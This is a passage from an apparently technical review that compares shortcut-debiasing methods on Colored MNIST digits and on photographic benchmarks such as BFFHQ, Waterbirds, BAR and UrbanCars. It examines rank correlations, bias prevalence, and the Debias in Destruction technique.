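| LfF | 62.0% | 2 | 73.1% | 7 | 25 |
| DisEnt | 60.0% | 3 | 71.7% | 8 | 25 |
| EnD | 36.7% | 4 | 75.4% | 5 | 1 |
| ERM | 34.6% | 5 | 73.5% | 6 | 1 |
| LNL | 34.5% | 6 | 76.2% | 2 | 16 |
| SoftCon | 31.3% | 7 | 76.1% | 3.5 | 12.25 |
| HEX | 24.6% | 8 | 76.1% | 3.5 | 20.25 |
| ReBias | 21.6% | 9 | 76.6% | 1 | 64 |

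The last column sums to 228.5, so $\rho = 1 - (6 \times 228.5)/(9 \times 80) = -0.90$. The best and worst methods on digits swapped ranks on faces.

Repeating the calculation at every conflict ratio gives less consistent results. Each entry is the rank correlation with the results on digits. The BAR columns cover only seven methods because LNL and EnD need bias labels that BAR doesn't have.

| Conflict ratio | BFFHQ, average | BFFHQ, conflicting | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, conflicting | BAR, average | BAR, conflicting |
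|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | −0.90 | −0.80 | −0.77 | +0.27 | – | – |
| 1% | −0.58 | +0.17 | −0.57 | +0.22 | +0.64 | +0.64 |
| 2% | −0.87 | −0.30 | −0.60 | −0.27 | – | – |
| 5% | −0.95 | −0.93 | −0.25 | +0.32 | +0.79 | +0.79 |
| 20% | +0.10 | 0.00 | +0.10 | −0.18 | +0.43 | +0.29 |

Average accuracy exaggerates how much the digit results disagree with those on BFFHQ and Waterbirds, because about 90% of the digit test images conflict with the bias, compared with half of the photographs. A method that gives up accuracy on aligned images to gain it on conflicting ones therefore does well on digits and badly on photographs, even if it behaves the same way on both. Measuring accuracy on conflicting images alone avoids this problem. By that measure, the ranking of methods on digits was still almost the reverse of the ranking on BFFHQ at ratios of 0.5% and 5%, but not at 1%. The digit results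 were almost no use for predicting the ranking on Waterbirds.

With only nine independent methods, a correlation beyond about ±0.7 would occur by chance roughly one time in twenty, and with seven methods the limit is about ±0.79. None of the Waterbirds correlations for conflicting accuracy comes near the limit, and the BAR correlation barely reaches it at one ratio. LfF, DisEnt and BiasEnsemble also share a weighting scheme, and their results tend to rise and fall together, so the comparison contains less information than nine independent methods would provide.

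Methods with different ranks can also have similar scores. When 0.5% of the training images were bias-conflicting, accuracy on bias-conflicting test images ranged from 13% to 64% on digits but only from 47% to 55% on BFFHQ, where the standard deviation between runs was as high as 4.4 points. On BAR, with 1% bias-conflicting training images, the average accuracies of the top five methods were within 1.5 points of each other, a difference of eight photographs.

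The strong negative correlation between digits and BFFHQ also depends on including the methods designed for a known bias. With only ERM and the three unsupervised methods, the correlation in conflicting accuracy at 0.5% is 0 between digits and BFFHQ, and +0.8 between digits and Waterbirds. Four methods are too few to establish much, but these results do not suggest that digits are actively misleading about unsupervised debiasing.

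The photographic datasets predicted each other no better than digits predicted them. At 0.5%, conflicting accuracy on BFFHQ and Waterbirds correlated at −0.08. At 1%, the order of methods on BAR correlated at +0.64 with the order on digits, +0.25 with BFFHQ and −0.39 with Waterbirds, so digits predicted BAR best.

### Why the order changed

The experiments on digits and photographs used different networks as well as different images. Lee and colleagues trained a small fully connected network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) on the digits. They trained ResNet-18 on the photographs, starting from random weights for BFFHQ and Waterbirds and from weights pretrained on ImageNet for BAR.

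They had also tried a network of four convolutional layers on the digits. They preferred the MLP partly because it trained faster and separated the nine methods more clearly at three of the five conflict ratios. Those are sensible reasons for choosing a development tool, but picking the network that produces larger differences may make the differences on digits larger than they would be elsewhere.

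Although ReBias was designed for colour and texture bias, in the table it came last on coloured digits and first on BFFHQ, where the bias is gender. The choice of network may explain this. The original ReBias experiments on Colored MNIST used convolutional layers, which suit its patch-based helper network. The digit results here used an MLP, which takes in the whole image at once, so ReBias may not have worked as intended.

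Network size also explains part of LfF's poor result on faces. In a separate experiment on BFFHQ at a conflict ratio of 1%, Lee and colleagues kept ResNet-18 for LfF's debiased model but replaced its auxiliary biased model with a smaller network.

| Biased model | Its accuracy on conflicting validation images | LfF, average | LfF, conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 74.0% | 73.4% | 60.7% |
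| Four convolutional layers | 58.0% | 80.8% | 64.4% |
| MLP | 57.0% | 80.5% | 66.6% |

ERM's average at that ratio was 78.1%, so this one change moved LfF from nearly 5 points behind ERM to more than 2 points ahead. The ResNet-18 had apparently learned too much about age to serve as a biased model. LfF's success in the digit experiments depended on having a small biased model, which the standard set-up for photographs doesn't use.

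SoftCon's result on Waterbirds also looks like an artefact. Its average accuracy of 78.0% was the best at a conflict ratio of 0.5%, but its average stayed between 77.7% and 78.0% at every ratio, while ERM's rose from 64% to 79%. On the standard test set, a model that always answers "landbird" scores 77.8%. Lee and colleagues used a larger test set and did not report its class proportions. If the proportions are similar, SoftCon may have learned little except that landbirds are common. Leaving SoftCon out raises the correlation between conflicting accuracy on digits and on Waterbirds at the 0.5% ratio from +0.27 to +0.60.

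Finally, the same conflict ratio gives very different numbers of conflicting images. At 0.5%, there are 230 conflicting digits but only 90 conflicting faces and 24 conflicting birds. Training ResNet-18 from random weights with 24 conflicting birds has little chance of working, and the scores vary widely. ERM's accuracy on conflicting birds was 37.2%, with a standard deviation of 16.7 points. Even at 2%, DisEnt's was 37.9%, with a standard deviation of 32.2 points.

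### Comparisons in which digits did better

The best evidence that digits can predict results on real images comes from Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*. They compared ten methods on three two-class tasks, and arranged each training set so that 95% of the images were aligned:

- grey digits (0–4 or 5–9), with thin or thick strokes as the bias attribute
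- chest X-rays with or without fluid around the lungs, with the patient's sex as the bias attribute
- scans of the retina with or without drusen (small deposits), with an artificial filter as the bias attribute.

The clearest test reversed the correlation, so that 95% of the test images were conflicting. The score was AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive image above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%.

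| Method | Digits | Chest X-rays | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 88% | 46% | 74% |
| Rebalancing the groups | 97% | 84% | 90% |
| Distance correlation | 92% | 49% | 88% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 98% | 85% | 98% |

Distance correlation here means a penalty on any statistical dependence between the target features and the bias features. Across all ten methods, results on digits have a rank correlation of +0.98 with results on X-rays and +0.90 with results on retinal scans. Both are far higher than chance would produce.

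The methods ranked in the same order on digits and medical images, but the best method improved on ERM by 10 points on digits, 24 on retinal scans and 39 on X-rays. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, by contrast, the gains were larger on digits than on photographs.

Several features of the study made agreement more likely. The bias was equally strong in all three datasets, and every task had two classes. Four of the ten methods combined rebalancing with another method in the list. Most importantly, all ten methods used bias labels in training, including the ERM baseline, which learned to predict the bias attribute alongside the target. Unsupervised methods have to find the conflicting images first, and how hard that is depends much more on the dataset. Müller and Berens's result is therefore good evidence about supervised debiasing but weaker evidence about LfF or JTT.

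An older comparison by Shrestha and colleagues suggests that the number of biases may matter more than whether the images are real. They ran eight methods on their grid of digits, on CelebA, and on GQA, a dataset of questions about photographs. The table shows four of the eight methods, with accuracies averaged over groups.

| Method | Biased MNIST | CelebA | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 42.0% | 80.3% | 44.8% |
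| LfF | 56.6% | 77.8% | 45.1% |
| Spectral decoupling | 41.3% | 88.6% | 46.9% |
| Group DRO | 27.2% | 88.5% | 26.4% |

LfF was the best of the eight methods on digits and the worst on CelebA, and Group DRO did nearly the opposite. The rank correlation is −0.48 between digits and CelebA, +0.67 between digits and GQA, and −0.07 between CelebA and GQA. CelebA has one main bias and four groups, while the digit grid has seven biases and GQA has a great many. Group DRO, which received labels for only one bias at a time, failed on both digits and GQA. With eight methods, and single runs on CelebA and GQA, none of these correlations is strong evidence by itself. The pattern is still plausible, because a digit dataset with many biases may resemble a messy photographic task more closely than a photographic dataset with one bias does.

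Settings also transferred badly. For LfF's $q$, Shrestha and colleagues found that the usual value of 0.7 gave 86% accuracy on the rarest CelebA group but low accuracy on the other groups, and that 0.1 worked best overall. Group DRO is known to need strong regularisation and a low learning rate on CelebA, but on the digits every method did best with weak regularisation and the highest learning rate tested.

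In the results that Pastore and colleagues collected, scores on artificially corrupted small photographs predicted scores on faces somewhat better than scores on coloured digits did. Six methods have scores on both Corrupted CIFAR-10 and BFFHQ, the face dataset, at a conflict ratio of 0.5%. MoDAD ranked fourth on Corrupted CIFAR-10 and first on BFFHQ, while BiaSwap ranked second and last. The correlation across the six methods is +0.2, but it rises to +0.7 without BiaSwap, whose BFFHQ score probably comes from an earlier version of the dataset. Among the remaining five methods, ERM was last on both datasets. Many of these scores come from different papers, so the comparison is less controlled than the one by Lee and colleagues.

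### When two benchmarks should agree

When benchmarks disagree, one of them may be a poor test, or they may test different things. To separate these possibilities, Bell and colleagues began with published results for 22 methods from Yang and colleagues' *Change is Hard*. The rankings of methods on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly similar. Results on Waterbirds were negatively correlated with those on NICO++, a collection of photographs of objects in settings such as grass, water or dim light. DFR, the best method on Waterbirds, was second from last on NICO++. Worst-group accuracy varied about as much between methods on both benchmarks, so the disagreement did not arise because scores on one were bunched near the top.

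Bell and colleagues propose three tests of a valid benchmark:

1. *ERM failure*: ordinary training should do much worse on some groups than on others.
2. *Discriminative power*: different methods should get different worst-group accuracies.
3. *Convergent validity*: the benchmark should agree more with benchmarks that pose a similar problem than with those that pose a different one.

The 2026 conference paper *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that ordinary training (ERM) often scores best on popular robustness benchmarks because their test data contain no harmful change in the spurious correlation. That can't explain the result on BFFHQ, where ERM was 49 percentage points less accurate on conflicting images than on aligned ones when 0.5% of the training images were conflicting.

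The third test needs a measure of similarity, and for this Bell and colleagues use $K$, their measure of how much harder a bias makes a task:

$$K = \log \frac{P(Y_{\text{worst}} \mid X_{\text{worst}}, M_{\text{RW}})}{P(Y_{\text{worst}} \mid X_{\text{worst}}, M_{\text{ERM}})}$$

Here $X_{\text{worst}}$ and $Y_{\text{worst}}$ are the images and classes of the worst test group. $M_{\text{ERM}}$ is an ordinary model, and $M_{\text{RW}}$ is the same network trained with each image weighted by the inverse of its group's size. If reweighting makes the correct classes much more probable, $K$ is high and the bias causes much of the task's difficulty. If it makes no difference, $K$ is zero.

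$K$ reflects how easily a particular network can learn the bias and the target, as well as how often they occur together. A simple count of co-occurrences would rate Colored MNIST as strongly biased even for a network that sees only shades of grey. Bell and colleagues checked $K$ on altered versions of Waterbirds. $K$ rose when they strengthened the correlation or added noise to the birds, and fell when they added noise to the backgrounds.

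The third test measures how quickly a benchmark's correlation with other benchmarks falls as the difference in $K$ grows. A value of 0.41 means that the correlation drops by 0.41 for each unit of difference in $K$. The table's last column gives this value, and the two middle columns give standard deviations in points.

| Benchmark | $K$ | Spread between groups under ERM | Spread between methods | Convergent validity |
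|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 0.24 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |

Colored MNIST passes all three tests, while ImageNetBG, which consists of real photographs, fails all of them and MultiNLI, a text dataset, fails the third. A benchmark can therefore be artificial and still be suitable. Colored MNIST has a $K$ fairly close to that of Waterbirds, and LISA, which trains on blends of two images, was the best method on both. NICO++ has a $K$ of −0.47, so its difficulty has little to do with a spurious correlation, which may be why different methods do best on it.

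Bell and colleagues probably used the two-class version of Colored MNIST, since their best method reached only 71%, just below the limit that flipped labels would set. Their result doesn't transfer directly to the ten-class digits in Lee and colleagues' comparison. They also didn't include BFFHQ or BAR.

#### Choosing a method from the closest benchmark

Bell and colleagues suggest choosing a method for a new dataset by calculating its $K$, finding the valid benchmark with the closest value, and using the method that did best on that benchmark. They tested this on eight datasets, treating each in turn as new. One alternative was to use the method with the best average over all benchmarks, which was Group DRO. The other was to use the method with the best average over only the valid benchmarks, which was ReSample, a method that draws images from small groups more often.

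| Dataset | Closest benchmark | Its best method | Best over all benchmarks | Best over valid benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | CheXpert | 87.4% | 87.2% | 85.4% |
| CheXpert | Citybirds | 74.0% | 71.8% | 74.2% |
| Citybirds | Waterbirds | 88.5% | 89.5% | 88.2% |
| Colored MNIST | Waterbirds | 71.1% | 70.8% | 71.0% |
| MetaShift | Colored MNIST | 72.3% | 75.9% | 80.0% |
| NICO++ | MetaShift | 35.6% | 33.3% | 35.6% |
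| Waterbirds | Citybirds | 86.7% | 84.8% | 85.6% |
| Dollar Street | NICO++ | 59.3% | 58.7% | 58.8% |
| Mean | | 71.8% | 71.5% | 72.3% |

All figures are worst-group accuracies. Bell and colleagues count the closest-benchmark rule as best on five of the eight datasets, though one of these, NICO++, is a tie. On average, the rule beat Group DRO by only about a third of a point and did half a point worse than using ReSample on every dataset. Waterbirds was also an easy case, because they made Citybirds as a copy of it with urban and rural backgrounds.

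The one large failure was on MetaShift, a set of photographs of cats and dogs indoors and outdoors, for which the closest valid benchmark was Colored MNIST. LISA, the best method on Colored MNIST, reached 72.3% on MetaShift, almost 8 points below ReSample. This is the only case in the table where results on digits were used to choose a method for photographs. However, the match was not very close (0.80 against 0.18), and NICO++ was almost as near.

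The rule also can't be used when the bias is unknown, because calculating $K$ requires group labels to reweight the training images and to find the worst test group. Someone with those labels could train a supervised method or test several candidate methods directly on the new dataset.

### How well photographic benchmarks agree with each other

The more recent *VB-Mitigator* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2025) provides software that runs 12 debiasing methods on seven datasets. Two of these are biased versions of MNIST, but the published results cover only image datasets other than digits, so they can't be used to compare digits with photographs. They do show how much agreement to expect between the non-digit datasets when one team runs all the experiments.

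| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAVias | 84.9% | 95.9% | 80.8% |
| JTT | 74.7% | 90.9% | 72.5% |
| LfF | 58.6% | 94.4% | 46.9% |
| DebiAN | 49.2% | 94.7% | 49.0% |
| Group DRO | 48.9% | 66.4% | 20.0% |

These are worst-group accuracies for five of the 12 methods. Across all 12, the rank correlation is +0.85 between CelebA and UrbanCars, but about +0.2 between Waterbirds and either of the others. CelebA contains ordinary photographs and UrbanCars contains composites, so the type of image doesn't explain why their rankings agree. A more likely reason for the low correlations with Waterbirds is that ten of the 12 methods scored between 90.9% and 95.9% on it, which leaves little room to rank them.

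For this comparison, Sarridis and colleagues took the method-specific settings from the original papers instead of tuning them. Group DRO's 66.4% on Waterbirds is far below the 82% to 91% that other teams report, which suggests that its settings did not suit this set-up. They also give no ERM score for the three datasets, so it is impossible to tell how much of LfF's unusually high 94.4% comes from debiasing. Still, a correlation of +0.2 between digits and Waterbirds should not count heavily against digits, because CelebA, which also consists of photographs, has no higher a correlation with Waterbirds.

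### What artificial data are good for

The main advantage of artificial data is that researchers can choose the bias and vary its strength. This allows experiments that photographs rarely permit, such as swapping the target and the bias, as Nam and colleagues did. Artificial data are therefore useful even if they don't predict which method will perform best on photographs.

One of the seven biases in Shrestha and colleagues' grid of digits was the digit's position. Ordinary convolutional networks hardly used it, and their accuracy on images with the usual and unusual positions differed by only 2 to 9 points. The researchers suspected that these networks could not use position, so they added layers that supply each pixel's coordinates. The difference grew to between 11 and 26 points, which showed that the harm from the bias depended on the network as well as the data. This would be difficult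 to show with photographs, because an object's position usually varies with its size and surroundings.

Researchers can also vary the share of bias-aligned images in a digit dataset to find the point at which a method stops being useful. Müller and Berens found no substantial gain over ERM on digits until more than 85% of the training images were aligned. At 95%, most methods gained 5 to 10 points. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that unsupervised methods did not help on digits with 80% aligned. In that study, they also did not help on two of the three photographic datasets.

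A second advantage of coloured digits is that their bias labels are correct by construction. Wrong labels therefore can't explain why a method fails to find the conflicting images, whereas on BFFHQ they might. Training on digits also takes little compute, so researchers can do many runs and check each part of a method separately, as Nam and colleagues did with LfF's special loss.

These advantages support using digits to study how a method works and when it fails. A method that can't beat ERM on strongly biased digits probably has a basic fault, unless the network is unsuitable, as it may have been for ReBias. Success on digits is much weaker evidence. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, a lead of 25 to 32 points over ERM on digits could come with no lead on faces. Shrestha and colleagues recommend testing both on datasets where the number and strength of biases can be controlled and on realistic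 ones, which would at least show whether a method's gains carry over to photographs.

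## Whether benchmark biases resemble those in collected data

In the three photographic datasets, as in coloured digits, almost every training image carries a feature that strongly suggests its class. Every digit has a colour, and every bird in Waterbirds has either water or land behind it. In the 2025 version of their paper, Kuang and colleagues argue that data collected in the ordinary way rarely look like this, and they expect most collected images to carry no strongly biased feature. They found that several unsupervised methods do worse than ordinary training when most images lack such a feature.

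### Magnitude and prevalence

A conflict ratio describes a whole dataset with one number, as if every value of the bias attribute were equally informative. Kuang and colleagues instead measure each value separately and call it a feature, such as "water". The *magnitude* of a feature $a$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

$$\rho_a = \sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{P(y \mid a)}$$

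Here $P(y)$ is the share of class $y$ in the whole dataset, and $P(y \mid a)$ is its share among images with the feature. The magnitude is zero if the two distributions are the same. For example, if 90% of all the birds are landbirds, a background on which 90% are landbirds provides no information about the class.

The *prevalence* of bias is the share of images that carry a feature with a magnitude above some threshold $\theta$:

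$$\text{prevalence} = \sum_{a:\ \rho_a > \theta} P(a)$$

Consider two collections of 1,000 bird photographs, each with equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds.

| Collection | Feature | Images | Share that are waterbirds | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | water | 500 | 95% | 0.83 |
| A | land | 500 | 5% | 0.83 |
| B | water | 100 | 95% | 0.83 |
| B | no water | 900 | 45% | 0.005 |

Water is equally informative in both collections. But at a threshold of 0.1, the prevalence is 1 in collection A and 0.1 in collection B, because the 900 photographs without water in B are bias-neutral. With two classes of equal size, a feature passes this threshold if it raises the probability of a class from 50% to about 71%.

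The same calculation for the Waterbirds training set gives magnitudes of about 0.96 for water and 0.44 for land, so its prevalence is 1. In BAR's official training set, each place appears with only one action, so every magnitude is infinite.

### Measurements on collected datasets

Kuang and colleagues found that biases had lower prevalence and magnitude in collected data than in the benchmarks. At a threshold of 0.1, prevalence was 0.08 in COCO, for gender and skateboards, and 0.15 in COMPAS, for race and risk level, compared with 1 in all the benchmarks. They also plotted two other collected datasets, one of census records and one of credit applications, and neither resembled the benchmarks.

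The COMPAS figure shows how much the measure depends on the threshold. African Americans, the group best known for being affected by bias in COMPAS, make up about half of the defendants in the commonly used version of the data, so a prevalence of 0.15 at this threshold can't include them.

CelebA is an exception. Its photographs were not composed or selected to create a bias, but with heavy make-up as the target and gender as the bias attribute, Kuang and colleagues found most images in the aligned groups, as in the benchmarks. Collected data can therefore have a high prevalence too.

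At the other extreme, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found a very sparse bias in ImageNet. Many of its training photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. Cartons are one of 1,000 classes, so these photographs make up at most about a thousandth of the training set. Yet when the researchers added a similar watermark to every validation image, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. The watermark covers part of each picture, which may explain some of the overall drop. But the average probability the network gave to "carton" also rose, from under 0.1% to more than 7%. A bias found in few training images can therefore greatly reduce accuracy if the feature becomes common after training.

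These examples support the claim that benchmarks cover only part of the range of real biases, but they don't establish what is typical. Kuang and colleagues give prevalence figures for only two collected datasets, one of which, COMPAS, contains records instead of images. They also chose pairs of attributes that earlier researchers had reported as biased. A different pair from COCO might give a very different figure.

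### Why high prevalence needs evenly split attributes

Kuang and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect low prevalence. It applies to two classes and a bias attribute with two values, and it uses a simpler measure of magnitude, the number of points by which a feature raises the probability of its usual class. If a share $s$ of the images show water, then

$$\rho_{\text{no water}} = \frac{s}{1-s}\;\rho_{\text{water}}$$

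In collection B, $s$ is 0.1 and water raises the probability of a waterbird by 45 points, from 50% to 95%. The absence of water therefore raises the probability of a landbird by only a ninth as much, or 5 points. The absence of a rare feature can't be very informative, even when its presence is, so both values can be strongly biased only if neither is rare.

From this they prove that as the required strength approaches its maximum, the share of images with water must approach the share of waterbirds. Matching shares aren't enough if both are small. The magnitudes in the table are KL divergences, calculated assuming that the two shares match and that water raises the probability of a waterbird by 90% of the largest possible increase.

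| Share of waterbirds and of water | Magnitude of water | Magnitude of land | Prevalence at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 10% | 1.85 | 0.14 | 1 |
| 5% | 2.04 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 1% | 2.23 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

As the shares shrink, water becomes more informative, and land becomes less informative until it no longer passes the threshold. Skateboards appear in few photographs, so COCO's low prevalence fits this pattern.

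At a low threshold, however, the requirement is fairly loose. In the table, a 10% to 90% split still gives a prevalence of 1. Waterbirds also has uneven shares, with 23% waterbirds and 26% water backgrounds. If the classes were equal, both backgrounds could pass a threshold of 0.1 with water in anywhere from about 30% to 70% of images. The theory explains why rare features produce low prevalence, but how often collected data have such features is an empirical question.

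### How bias-neutral images mislead the auxiliary model

Aligned images dominate a dataset like collection A, so an auxiliary model can classify nearly every image from the background. In collection B, the background doesn't help classify 900 of the 1,000 images, so the auxiliary model has to learn features of the birds to reduce its loss on those images.

Once the auxiliary model classifies the neutral images correctly, its loss on them is low, and LfF's weighting treats a low loss as a sign of bias. If the auxiliary model classifies a neutral image correctly with 90% confidence and the debiased model does so with 60%, the image gets a weight of only 0.17. The final classifier therefore learns least from the images that are most useful for learning the target without interference from the bias. Kuang and colleagues tracked the weights during training and found that the neutral images did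 receive low weights.

They tested the consequences on four versions of ten-class Colored MNIST. A colour appears with its usual digit 98% of the time when the bias is strong and 50% when it is weak. The table gives average accuracy on a balanced test set.

| Bias in the training data | ERM | LfF | DisEnt | LfF with BiasEnsemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, all ten colours | 53.4% | 64.6% | 67.4% | 67.6% |
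| Strong, one colour | 89.8% | 63.3% | 72.2% | 82.3% |
| Weak, all ten colours | 91.7% | 69.7% | 74.9% | 83.5% |
| None | 94.1% | 70.2% | 75.2% | 84.1% |

All three debiasing methods outperform ERM in the first row, which resembles the usual benchmark, and do worse than ERM in the other three. LfF loses 24 points on data without any bias. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, LfF was 4 points ahead of ERM under the strong bias and 16 points behind it with no bias.

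Neglect of neutral images can't be the only reason LfF loses accuracy, because LfF also loses accuracy when there is no bias. Every image is then neutral, so no conflicting images take weight away from the rest. The loss in that case is probably due to LfF concentrating on digits that are hard for other reasons, such as bad handwriting.

### Destroying the target features

Kuang and colleagues propose a small change called Debias in Destruction (DiD). DiD cuts each image given to the auxiliary model into square patches and shuffles the patches. This destroys the shape of the digit or bird but leaves colours and textures largely intact, so the auxiliary model can still learn the bias. The debiased model trains on the original images. DiD needs no knowledge of the bias, but someone must decide which features define the target. For hair colour in CelebA, Kuang and colleagues made the images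 grey instead of shuffling them, and for text they shuffled the words.

On coloured digits, DiD raised LfF's average accuracy to about 91% under the weak bias, 89.1% with one biased colour and 93.2% with no bias. It added only 3.4 points under the strong bias in all colours, where the auxiliary model already worked fairly well.

DiD also helped on BAR and Waterbirds, both with 5% of the training images conflicting and a ResNet-18 trained from scratch.

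| Method | BAR | BAR with DiD | Waterbirds | Waterbirds with DiD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 35.3% | – | 56.5% | – |
| LfF | 37.7% | 41.1% | 50.0% | 54.5% |
| DisEnt | 59.1% | 63.0% | 56.8% | 68.0% |

DiD's gains were under 2 points when LfF and DisEnt already used BiasEnsemble, which is also designed to keep the auxiliary model biased. In a separate Waterbirds experiment with a ResNet-50, DiD raised JTT's worst-group accuracy from 65.3% to 82.7%, close to Group DRO's 83.5%.

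The table's Waterbirds columns are less clear. Kuang and colleagues describe them as worst-group accuracies, but LfF scored 50.02% with a standard deviation of 0.00 over three runs. A model that always gives the same answer would have a class-averaged accuracy of about 50% and a worst-group accuracy of 0%. The column therefore looks like a balanced average, and LfF probably learned nothing on Waterbirds.

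DiD should work best when the bias survives shuffling, as colour and scenery do. In BFFHQ, both age and gender depend partly on the arrangement of a face, so shuffling might destroy the bias along with the target. Kuang and colleagues didn't test this. Patch size also matters. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with one biased type of damage, patches 8 pixels wide raised LfF's average from 54.2% to 63.1%, while patches of 2, 4 or 16 pixels changed it by less than 2 points.

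### How far the experiments support the argument

BAR and Waterbirds both have high bias prevalence, so gains on them are not evidence about performance at low prevalence. The argument about low prevalence relies on artificial digits and artificially damaged photographs, and even these don't reproduce what Kuang and colleagues measured in COCO and COMPAS.

They call the weak bias a low-prevalence one. But each of its ten colours has a magnitude of about 0.37, so at the threshold of 0.1 the prevalence is 1 and, by their classification, no image is bias-neutral. The version with one biased colour is closer to a low-prevalence bias. But if all ten colours are equally common, about 98% of the images of one digit have the biased colour, and images in any other colour almost never show that digit. The other nine colours then have a magnitude of about 0.29, which also exceeds 0.1. A higher threshold,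 such as 0.5, would give this version a prevalence of 0.1.

*A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* (2021) describes a two-class task with photographs from CIFAR-10. A randomly chosen 30% of the training images had a short red or blue line in one corner, and the line's colour indicated the class. One test set had lines with the same colours as in training, one had the colours swapped between classes, and a third had no lines. The third set directly measures accuracy on neutral images, which can't be measured with only aligned and conflicting images.

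DiD also does not make debiasing worthwhile when the bias is weak or sparse. No method with DiD exceeded ERM's average accuracy on the weakly biased, sparsely biased or unbiased versions of either dataset. The clearest benefit was on conflicting digits when one colour was biased, where LfF with DiD scored 90.5% and ERM 85.2%. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, ERM did slightly better in the same comparison. Lee and colleagues similarly found almost no gain in average accuracy over ERM when 20% of the training images conflicted with the bias.

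Results on collected data are less discouraging. The table gives worst-group accuracy on CelebA and on two text datasets, CivilComments (whether a comment is toxic) and MultiNLI (whether one sentence follows from another).

| Dataset | ERM | JTT | JTT with DiD | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 45.6% | 73.1% | 81.6% | 91.5% |
| CivilComments | 50.9% | 59.5% | 65.9% | 80.2% |
| MultiNLI | 76.4% | 73.0% | 75.7% | 78.7% |

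JTT beat ERM on two of the three datasets even without DiD, so existing methods don't always fail on collected data. On CelebA, though, JTT's average accuracy was 15 points below ERM's.

Some other methods also perform better than LfF on unbiased data, as MoDAD and Diffusing DeBias did on the original CIFAR-10. The harm may therefore come more from LfF's way of weighting images, which DisEnt shares, than from using an auxiliary model in itself.

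Li and colleagues, who introduced DebiAN, tested classifiers on ordinarily collected photographs with no designed bias. They trained the classifiers on ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and classrooms, from the Places collection and tested them on another collection, LSUN. ERM scored 79.3%, LfF 71.1% and DebiAN 80.0%, so DebiAN's gain over ERM was small. The researchers were promoting a competitor to LfF, but LfF's 8-point loss agrees with what Kuang and colleagues saw on unbiased data.

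### Several biases at once

An image is bias-neutral only with respect to the attribute someone measured. A COCO photograph without a skateboard may still show a necktie or a kitchen, which could also correlate with gender. Even if each biased attribute is rare, most images can still contain at least one.

Li and colleagues built Multi-Color MNIST to test debiasing methods on two biases at once. The left and right halves of each image's background are coloured separately. The left half has the digit's usual colour in 99% of training images, and the right half does in 95%. The table gives test accuracy.

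| Left colour | Right colour | ERM | LfF | DebiAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aligned | aligned | 100.0% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| aligned | conflicting | 97.1% | 4.7% | 95.6% |
| conflicting | aligned | 27.5% | 98.6% | 76.5% |
| conflicting | conflicting | 5.2% | 5.1% | 16.0% |
| Mean | | 57.4% | 52.0% | 72.0% |

ERM relies mainly on the left colour. LfF stops using it and relies on the right colour. Its auxiliary model separated aligned from conflicting images perfectly for the left colour, but did no better than chance for the right. LfF therefore gave extra weight to images with an unusual left colour, and if the two colours are independent, 95% of those still have the usual right colour. DebiAN did best overall, but its 16.0% accuracy on images where neither colour helps is only slightly above the 10% expected from guessing.

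A researcher who had labels only for the left colour would wrongly conclude that LfF was a large success. Averaged over right colours, its accuracy on images with a conflicting left colour was 52%, compared with 16% for ERM. But on images with a conflicting right colour, its accuracy was 5%, compared with 51% for ERM.

Adding a second bias to the training data doesn't always lower accuracy. *MiMu* (2025) compares image classifiers trained on data with a biased background, a biased watermark, or both. The background bias reduced accuracy more than the watermark bias. With both present, the network relied less on the background, and its accuracy was between the two single-bias results.

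#### UrbanCars

Li, Evtimov and colleagues built UrbanCars, a dataset of composite car pictures in which both the background and a nearby object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, are bias attributes. In the training set, the background and the object each match the type of car 95% of the time, independently of each other. According to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, each class has 4,000 training images, so only 10 per class have both a mismatched background and a mismatched object.

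Worst-group accuracy mostly reflects the cars whose background and accompanying object are both unusual, so the dataset's makers added three scores. Each is the drop from accuracy on data with the training proportions to accuracy on images with an unusual background, an unusual object, or both. They report that many methods, including some designed to counter such biases, reduced reliance on one cue but increased reliance on another.

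The combined score matters because the background score alone can make a classifier look fairly robust. JTT's accuracy dropped by 8.1 points when only the background was unusual but by 40.1 points when the object was unusual too, according to figures collected by Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues (2025) in *MAVias*.

Mertia and colleagues found a similar problem with methods that ask a language model to name the likely bias and then remove it from CLIP's output. One of these, PRISM, outperformed a linear classifier without debiasing on both BAR and BFFHQ. The table gives accuracy on UrbanCars for the worst group in which both cues are unusual.

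| Method | Bias named by a language model | True biases supplied |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 3.2% | 17.7% |
| PRISM-mini | 11.3% | 21.0% |

The undebiased classifier scored 38.7%, so even the correct names didn't make these methods effective. Mertia and colleagues suggest that CLIP represents background and object in overlapping ways, so removing one leaves part of the other for the classifier to use. Their method, which needs no names, reached 81.2%. It moved apart similar pairs from different classes, and 94.8% of those pairs shared at least one of the two biases, compared with 18.1% of all pairs from different classes.

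### Biases that nobody listed

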